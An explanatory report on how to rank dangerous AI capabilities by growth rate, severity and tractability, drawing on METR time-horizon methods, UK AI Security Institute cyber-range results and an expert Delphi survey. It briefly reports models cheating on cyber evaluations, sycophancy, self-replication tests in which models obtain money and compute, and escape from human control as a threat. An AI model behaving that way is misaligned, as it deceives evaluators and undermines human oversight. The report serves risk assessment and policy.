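# Ranking dangerous AI capabilities by growth rate, severity and tractability

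## What does it mean to rank dangerous AI capabilities?

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause or enable serious harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. These systems are mostly general-purpose models like Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, which write code, answer scientific questions and hold conversations. Many of their useful skills can also be used for harm, and some of those skills have improved much faster than others. Companies, governments, funders and researchers have limited time and money, so they have to rank dangerous capabilities, whether or not they write the ranking down, by deciding which to test for, guard against and study first.

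People who disagree about how to rank dangerous AI capabilities are often comparing different things. One side cites a test score, the other replies that nothing terrible has happened yet, and both can be right. Distinguishing between capability, threat, risk and harm helps to avoid this confusion.

### From capability to harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter a good deal. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026 the institute watched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable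 test networks, after testers had told it to attack and given it network access. The software around a model also matters. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes how better tools and instructions raised one model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points, with no change to the model itself.

A threat adds a person and a purpose. In the network example, the person might be a criminal who rents ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and wants money from a group of schools. A model that takes over the tedious parts of the job could be enough for this criminal, even if it can't do the whole job.

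Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Estimating risk from a test score means estimating several things the test does not measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by a team that includes the non-profit SaferAI, presents nine models of cyberattacks for making these estimates. The team split each attack into steps, then asked human and simulated experts how a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they cause.

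A hypothetical example shows why the split is useful. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack ten schools a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause £200,000 of damage per success. The expected loss is £10 million a year. If AI lets each group attack twice as often and succeed 10% of the time, the expected loss rises to £40 million a year, even though each successful attack does the same damage as before.

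Harm means what has actually happened. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) reports that between 10 and 19 September 2026 a criminal using ransomware from a group called 3AM broke into the network of a group of UK schools, copied 40 finance-related files and encrypted 37 machines. The evidence that AI took part is indirect. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu), the investigators' account from the security company Bitdefender, relies largely on timing. After a command failed, the attacker tried again within 40 to 101 seconds, and a complete rewrite took no longer than a one-word fix, but moving on to a new task took minutes. That pattern fits a person choosing the steps and a language model handling the retries. But the investigators never had access to the attacker's machine, so they do not know which model it was or whether somebody was copying text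 back and forth.

It is even harder to tell how much of the damage the AI caused. The investigators judged that these criminals already had the skill and money the attack needed, so much of the harm might have occurred anyway. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools, and a ranking of AI capabilities ought to be based on this added risk. Severity also varies widely within one kind of attack. *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026) reports that when the Commission confirmed an AI-assisted attack in November 2026, it had taken some services offline but had no evidence of a data breach.

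Confusing the levels produces bad arguments in both directions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examines one from sceptics, who pointed out that another model, GPT-5.5, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its release. The absence of a catastrophe is decent evidence about near-term harm but weak evidence about capability, because defenders may have patched in time, or attackers may not yet have learned to use the model.

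### The capabilities on the list

Five capabilities appear in most rankings. One is cyberattack, which covers finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, and moving through a network to steal, lock or destroy what is there. An attacker needs to both find and exploit flaws, and a model can be much better at one than the other.

Biological and chemical weapons assistance means helping someone plan, make or troubleshoot a dangerous agent. Companies usually classify it under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). The worry is mostly about people who could not do this without help. In one UK AI Security Institute study, non-experts with access to advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet.

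AI research automation is the use of AI systems to carry out or speed up AI research and development. It belongs on a list of dangerous capabilities, even though it has no obvious victim, because faster research could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare safeguards.

Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. When evaluators assess autonomy, they also test for skills that would help a system escape human control, such as copying itself onto new computers. The UK institute includes simplified AI research tasks in its autonomy tests, but a system could speed up research a great deal even under close supervision.

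The persuasion and social influence category covers changing what people believe or do, whether through mass disinformation or a long private conversation. Bengio and colleagues separate persuasion, which includes honest argument, from manipulation, which works without the person's full awareness. European rules and some company documents use the narrower term "harmful manipulation". Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests, also belongs here. It fits the four-part scheme awkwardly because nobody has to intend the harm, so an analyst who starts by looking for an attacker will miss it. The same is true of a system that escapes its operators' control.

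### Why the capabilities grow unevenly

Part of the answer lies in how companies train models. In pre-training, a model learns patterns from an enormous collection of text and other data, and it improves across whatever the data covers, such as facts, languages, styles of argument, chemistry and code. In post-training, developers refine the model, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and so requires a way to tell them apart.

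A verifiable task is one whose result a program can check automatically, which makes it easy to decide what to reward. The reward for a mathematics problem can be 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, and a computer can repeat that check as often as the developer likes. Open-ended conversation has no reference answer, so developers collect human preferences, train a second model (a reward model) to predict them, and use its scores as the reward. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, with especially strong gains in mathematics, coding and science. Coding and mathematics therefore have a direct source of growth in addition to general improvements in AI.

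Hacking, like coding, is quick to check. In many practice exercises the target machine holds a short piece of text, a "flag", and a system succeeds if it retrieves it. Much AI research also consists of code that runs or fails and experiments that return a number. Laboratory biology is slower to check. The UK institute scored model-written protocols against a ten-point rubric and then had to try selected ones in a real laboratory. Persuasion is slower still, because somebody has to find out whether a person changed their mind and whether the change lasted. Cyberattack and AI research automation will therefore probably improve faster than the other two, and cyber capabilities, at least, have grown quickly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites a UK government assessment that they double every four months.

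The line between checkable and uncheckable is blurry, though. A buggy program can pass a limited set of tests, and a correct one can fail because of a formatting problem. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning produced smaller gains in code than in mathematics. Broad pre-training can also greatly improve a capability without any checker, as it seems to have done with scientific knowledge. The UK institute found models beating biology PhDs on its open-ended questions as early as 2024.

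Skills also transfer from one domain to another. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by applying reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts to a small model that had only been through pre-training. They varied only where the prompts came from and what kind of reward the model received. The table gives three of their results, as percentages. The conversation column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, after a correction for length.

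| Reinforcement learning in Yin and colleagues | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics prompts, automatic checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics raised coding scores by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but only to a point, and more training of the same kind did not help. A comparison model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts reached 30.3 on the conversation test. Training on chat raised mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics did, so for models of this size, automatic checking is not the only way to improve coding. Training only on checkable tasks produces a strong coder that is mediocre at conversation, while training on conversation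 gives a developer much of both abilities. The models were small by current standards and another language model judged the conversations, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest systems. A model that converses pleasingly is also not necessarily persuasive.

Spillover can even be negative. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved performance on puzzles but often reduced it on coding, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues saw. The effect evidently depends on the model and the training recipe, so it is a poor basis for confident forecasts.

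Mythos Preview is the case with the most at stake. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, and its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. A researcher writing in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) doubts that general progress explains so large a jump and suspects explicit reinforcement learning instead. Anthropic's account deserves more weight, because the company knows how it trained the model and the researcher is guessing from outside. But the disagreement matters for ranking because it affects whether companies can choose how fast hacking skill grows. They can if the skill takes deliberate training. If it comes with coding skill, every company that builds a model good at coding will also build one good at hacking, even if it decides not to train on hacking.

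### Who ranks, and what each allocates

Companies allocate tests and safeguards. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance or size of a harm, whether it sits inside the model, around it or in society at large. Many developers set out their priorities in a safety framework, a published document that names the capabilities the company tracks. The framework also sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the company says stronger safeguards are required, and it describes those safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Companies also decide who can use a model. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations and offered them $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and patch flaws before similar models became widely available.

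Governments assign staff at their testing institutes and write laws. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists testing before and after release, joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre, and a research fund, the Alignment Project, for problems such as unintended autonomous behaviour. Private funders award grants, which determine whether a small field has ten full-time researchers or a hundred. Researchers choose what to specialise in, but somebody who has spent five years learning virology cannot quickly become a network security specialist when the ranking changes.

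Each of them needs answers to roughly the same questions. How fast is the capability growing? How severe would the harm be, and how likely is it? How tractable is the problem, meaning how much of it would a given proportional increase in effort solve? How neglected is it, meaning how few resources already go to it? A fast-growing capability may deserve little extra money if thousands of well-paid people are already working on defences, and a slow-growing one may deserve a lot if nobody is.

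Turning the answers into a ranking requires deciding how much weight to give each one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sorts risks by urgency, severity and reversibility. It recommends quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, long-term monitoring for harms that accumulate slowly, and testing and thresholds before release for severe harms that are hard to reverse. Because it gives a lot of weight to harm that has already occurred, it names crime and misuse, the integrity of information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns. An analyst who gave more weight to growth and to the worst case would rank loss of control much higher.

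Between 2024 and 2026, many Western companies and government institutes moved in that second direction. Their attention shifted from misinformation, a leading worry in 2024, to cyberattacks, AI research automation and autonomy. The International AI Safety Report also narrowed its scope. Its 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered. The place of information integrity in the ranking by Qiao and colleagues shows that the shift was not universal.

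## How fast is each dangerous capability growing?

Growth rates are easiest to compare when tests share a unit. Tests of software work and hacking share the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs. The time a horizon takes to double is its doubling time. Biology and persuasion have no equivalent measure, so the evidence on them takes a different form.

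### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, developed the method. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. In one of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, the model has to pick the shell script from a list of four files. In a task that takes a person eight hours, the model has to write new code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

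The researchers then timed professionals with about five years' experience on average as they did the tasks, recording more than 800 attempts. They set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks they had no timings and relied on estimates.

Next, each model attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's decline:

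P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers pick the values of h and β that best match the model's results.

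Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. The curve then predicts about 77% success on half-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, five times shorter than its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. Horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (2025). The best-fitting line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The researchers trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, because a batch of unusually easy tasks raises every model's score together.

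A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, and always failed on another third. The human times are for people new to the work. On some of METR's own programming work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so an insider might finish a "two-hour" task in under half an hour.

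Growth has sped up since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models after revising its task suite in January 2026, and most results fell within the earlier margins of error. By May, though, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

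In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

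### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same method for cyberattack skills. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate as 4.7 months. Some of that apparent acceleration may come from the choice of starting date. AISI's Trends Report, which also gives the eight-month figure, uses results going back to early 2023 and treats eight months as an upper bound. The 4.7-month estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared.

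These horizons are for 80% reliability, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per task. Under those conditions, AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. The trend estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, but it depends on a small number of long tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have attempted them.

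Then two models went far above both trends. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. If a model passes everything, evaluators learn only that its horizon is at least as long as the hardest tasks. AISI could not tell whether the two results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it could not calculate a horizon without the token limit.

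Evidence of later progress comes mostly from cyber ranges, simulated networks like those Mythos Preview attacked in April 2026. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to solve another range, Cooling Tower.

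Zero Energy is a cyber test that was supposed to stay unsolved for longer than it did. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, added stronger security controls and left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times out of 11, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168.

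AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. The result is still strong evidence of capability, because the models had to find routes that the designers had not planted.

The jump from no successes to 11 out of 11 may overstate the improvement, because small gains on each step of a range can greatly increase the number of completed attacks. If an attack requires 30 steps in a row with no retries, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 4% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 74%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, shows more gradual improvement between the same two models. In its tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and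 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category.

### AI research

The most prominent figure for AI research automation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews.

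Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

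The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos, but thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

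*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would still be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without that help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment, though on a single task. Participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups had AI, this measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not the total benefit of using AI.

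None of this amounts to full automation. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better at verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work that the research group Epoch AI needed done. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index.

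### Biology, self-replication and persuasion

Elsewhere, evaluators mostly report success rates or scores relative to experts. The table shows how some results in the UK AI Security Institute's tests changed up to late 2025. The first two rows compare models' scores with human experts' scores, and the others give the share of tasks the best models completed.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
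|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts (2022) | 60% above experts (2025) |
| Laboratory troubleshooting advice | Above experts for the first time (mid-2024) | Almost 90% above experts (2025) |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Software tasks of at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |

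The gain on biology questions was fast, taking about three years. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work from photographs, such as images of bacterial colonies. In AISI's internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. That difference is weak evidence that the model helped, because heavier users may also have been more persistent.

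Progress was less even on longer tasks. Models learned to find the right DNA sequences online but still struggled to design a complete plasmid, a ring of DNA that genetic engineers use. They made mistakes such as joining the pieces in the wrong order. The self-replication results were similarly uneven. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to those machines.

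Persuasion has no natural task length, so researchers usually measure how far people's stated opinions move after they read a message or talk to a model, then compare models of different sizes and ages. AISI found that persuasive capabilities were increasing and published large-scale experiments on the subject in *Science* in December 2025. But persuasion can increase steadily without doubling at regular intervals. For instance, if every tenfold increase in computing power added one percentage point, moving opinion by ten points instead of five would take 100,000 times as much computing power.

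### Why the rates do not share a scale

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that putting results like these on one chart cannot show which capability is growing fastest, because AI capability has no unit that, like the degree Celsius, means the same amount everywhere on the scale. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. A small rise in score might be the difference between a model that nearly completes an attack and one that completes it.

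Percentages make this worse because they have a ceiling. Experts scored 44% on AISI's biology troubleshooting questions, so a model that does almost 90% better scores a little over 80%. That score cannot double, however much more useful the next model is. Time horizons avoid the ceiling as long as evaluators keep adding longer tasks, but they also have a version of Lewis's problem. Going from 20 hours to 40 is one doubling, just like going from one hour to two, but nobody knows whether both add a similar amount of danger.

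METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons, and expects horizons for all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. An average horizon for AI would therefore be a poor guide to any particular dangerous capability.

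The choice of tasks could also skew the measured growth rate. METR's original suite used only tasks that software could score, which are also the tasks developers find easiest to train on. To check for this, Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. This is good evidence that progress on messy work had not plateaued by early 2025, at least for tasks that can be scored automatically. It doesn't extend to judging research ideas, where the November results were much poorer.

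Test conditions can raise or lower an estimate. Token limits lower scores, and AISI found that raising them changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. Cheating raises scores, and AISI found it in all of its cyber evaluations. Tests can also omit obstacles that a real attacker must overcome, which can matter more than token limits or cheating. For example, a cyber range without defenders has nobody who might notice an intrusion and shut it down, and a written biology test doesn't require growing, handling or checking the material. Because of these obstacles, a model's score could rise for years before the real danger does, or the danger could rise suddenly once the last obstacle is gone.

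### From growth rate to arrival date

Somebody deciding what to prepare for first needs to know when a capability will reach a dangerous level. If growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant, the calculation is short:

time to threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, a working week. A capability now at one hour would need about 5.3 doublings to get there. The table shows this capability growing at each of AISI's two cyber doubling times, alongside a hypothetical capability that starts at 20 hours but grows slowly.

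| Current horizon | Doubling time | Doublings to 40 hours | Time to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 months | 5.3 | About 43 months |
| 1 hour | 4.7 months | 5.3 | About 25 months |
| 20 hours | 12 months | 1 | 12 months |

The slowest-growing capability arrives first, more than a year ahead of the fastest. The order of arrival therefore depends on the starting point and the threshold as well as the growth rate. At a threshold of about 138 hours, the capability doubling every 4.7 months and the one doubling every year would both arrive after roughly 33 months. At a higher threshold, the faster-growing one would arrive first. Each capability also needs its own threshold, since a model might enable a serious cyberattack at a horizon too short for running a research programme.

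Each factor-of-two error in a capability's estimated current level shifts its forecast date by exactly one doubling time. If the slow capability is really at 10 hours, it arrives a year later than expected. The same error for the fastest capability shifts its date by less than five months. Forecasts for fast-growing capabilities are less sensitive to errors in the current level, but more sensitive to changes in the trend.

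At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon should have taken about 23 months to grow from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by May 2026, about eight months later, Mythos Preview was completing all six eight-hour tasks in the suite. Six tasks are too few to estimate the horizon precisely, but the forecast was clearly much too slow.

AI research automation could cause more misses of this kind. If it halved every doubling time, all the dates would come sooner but their order would stay the same. However, METR's estimated speed-up is for well-specified tasks, which are more common in hacking than in biology or persuasion. If only the fastest-growing capability in the table sped up, with its doubling time falling from 4.7 months to 2.35, it would reach 40 hours in about twelve and a half months, at almost the same time as the capability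 that began at 20 hours.

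## How are likelihood and severity scored?

To work out how much damage to expect from a capability, an analyst needs to estimate how likely a harm is and how large it would be, and then find a way to combine the two. Knowing when the capability will arrive is not enough to predict the damage.

### Expected harm and the risk matrix

The usual combination is expected harm. The analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability (p) of each by its size (h), and adds up the results:

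expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + (p₃ × h₃) + …

A type of cyberattack might have a 90% chance of costing nothing over a year, a 9% chance of costing $10 million and a 1% chance of costing $1 billion. Its expected harm would be $10.9 million, and more than nine-tenths of that would come from the $1 billion outcome.

Organisations that lack such numbers often use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell gives a priority, often as a colour from green to red. Cox (2008) noted in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that they were popular in fields from terrorism to highway construction, but that little research had tested whether they improve decisions. Talbot (2018) thinks they are still useful for keeping a workshop on track and showing complicated data at a glance.

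Cox's objections are mostly mathematical. Because the bands are wide, very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can outrank a larger one. For example, a matrix might number its bands from 1 to 3 and multiply the two numbers to get a score. Its likelihood bands end at 10%, 50% and 100%, and its severity bands at $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion. A 9% chance of losing $9 billion scores 1 × 3 = 3. A 12% chance of losing $2 million scores 2 × 2 = 4, so it ranks higher, even though its expected loss is only $240,000, compared with $810 million for the first risk.

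Risk matrices do worst when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides both at 0.5, and the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15 is rated medium because one number is above 0.5, and its expected harm is 0.09. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low, but its expected harm is 0.14. Every medium risk in this example has lower expected harm than every low risk, so choosing between them at random would work better than using the matrix. AI risks may well follow a similar pattern. Wrong answers from chatbots are common and mostly do little damage, while an engineered pandemic would be rare and enormously harmful.

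Better design can reduce these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a matrix agrees with the numerical ranking only if its designer follows certain rules.

### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 AI risks using a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The list went well beyond dangerous capabilities, to risks such as discrimination, loss of privacy and environmental harm. Experts scored only the risks they knew about, so each score is based on answers from between 34 and 163 people.

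For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, defined the levels for ten kinds of harm. If a risk could cause several kinds, the experts were to use the highest level. The table shows three of the ten.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
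|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
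| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

Some of the ranking is already built into this scale. Election interference counts as minor, the same level as an accident that injures people but kills nobody, so anyone who thinks that is too low will also think the scores for disinformation are too low. The scale also has no level for a loss of $50 billion, because after a pilot the team raised the threshold for financial catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion. They did this because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

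The experts scored every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

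These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

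"Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently. Deliberate disinformation was a separate risk and did not make the top five for severity. All the experts also picked the three risks that worried them most, whether or not they had expertise in them. Disinformation and influence came third on that question, chosen by 22.1%, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%). Overreliance on AI came eighth on the same question but twentieth for severity.

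Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

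Among the top five, mitigation made an especially large difference to competitive dynamics, cutting the chance of catastrophe by more than half, compared with about 40% for power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues warn that this difference could have explanations other than competitive dynamics being more tractable. Mitigations may already be under way for some risks, and a risk that starts higher has more room to fall.

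The experts' written comments partly fit the tractability explanation. One saw "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics", such as setting up a shared insurer through which developers would police each other. Another called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are well placed to capture its benefits. One expert argued that dangerous capabilities are hard to predict and control because they emerge as developers scale up their systems. An expert on cyberattacks compared them to earthquakes, which societies cannot prevent but can learn to recover from. Another doubted that any amount of money could keep the damage from false information below $100 billion over five years.

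The survey never asked how tractable each risk was, as Saeri and colleagues say, but MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, presents several comments of this kind as expert views on tractability. The comments show why some individuals were hopeful or gloomy, but they are weak evidence of what the whole panel thought.

### What the averages hide

The mean severity scores have a problem that also affects risk matrices. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, part of the study's online dashboard, explains how the calculation works. If experts give a risk a 20% chance of being negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic, the dashboard multiplies each level's number by its probability and adds up the results:

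0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55

This scoring treats the step from severe to catastrophic as the same size as the step from negligible to minor. A risk that is certain to be substantial scores 3.0, and so does a risk split evenly between negligible and catastrophic, because half of 1 plus half of 5 is 3. If each level were instead ten times worse than the one before, with values of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the first risk would have an expected harm of 100 and the second about 5,000, which is fifty times as much.

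A factor of ten per level is cautious, because the study's own bands for financial loss mostly rise by a factor of 100. At that rate, the second risk would be about 5,000 times worse than the first. In the dashboard's example, the 5% chance of catastrophe contributes only a tenth of the score of 2.55, but it contributes 73% of the expected harm if each level is ten times as harmful as the one below.

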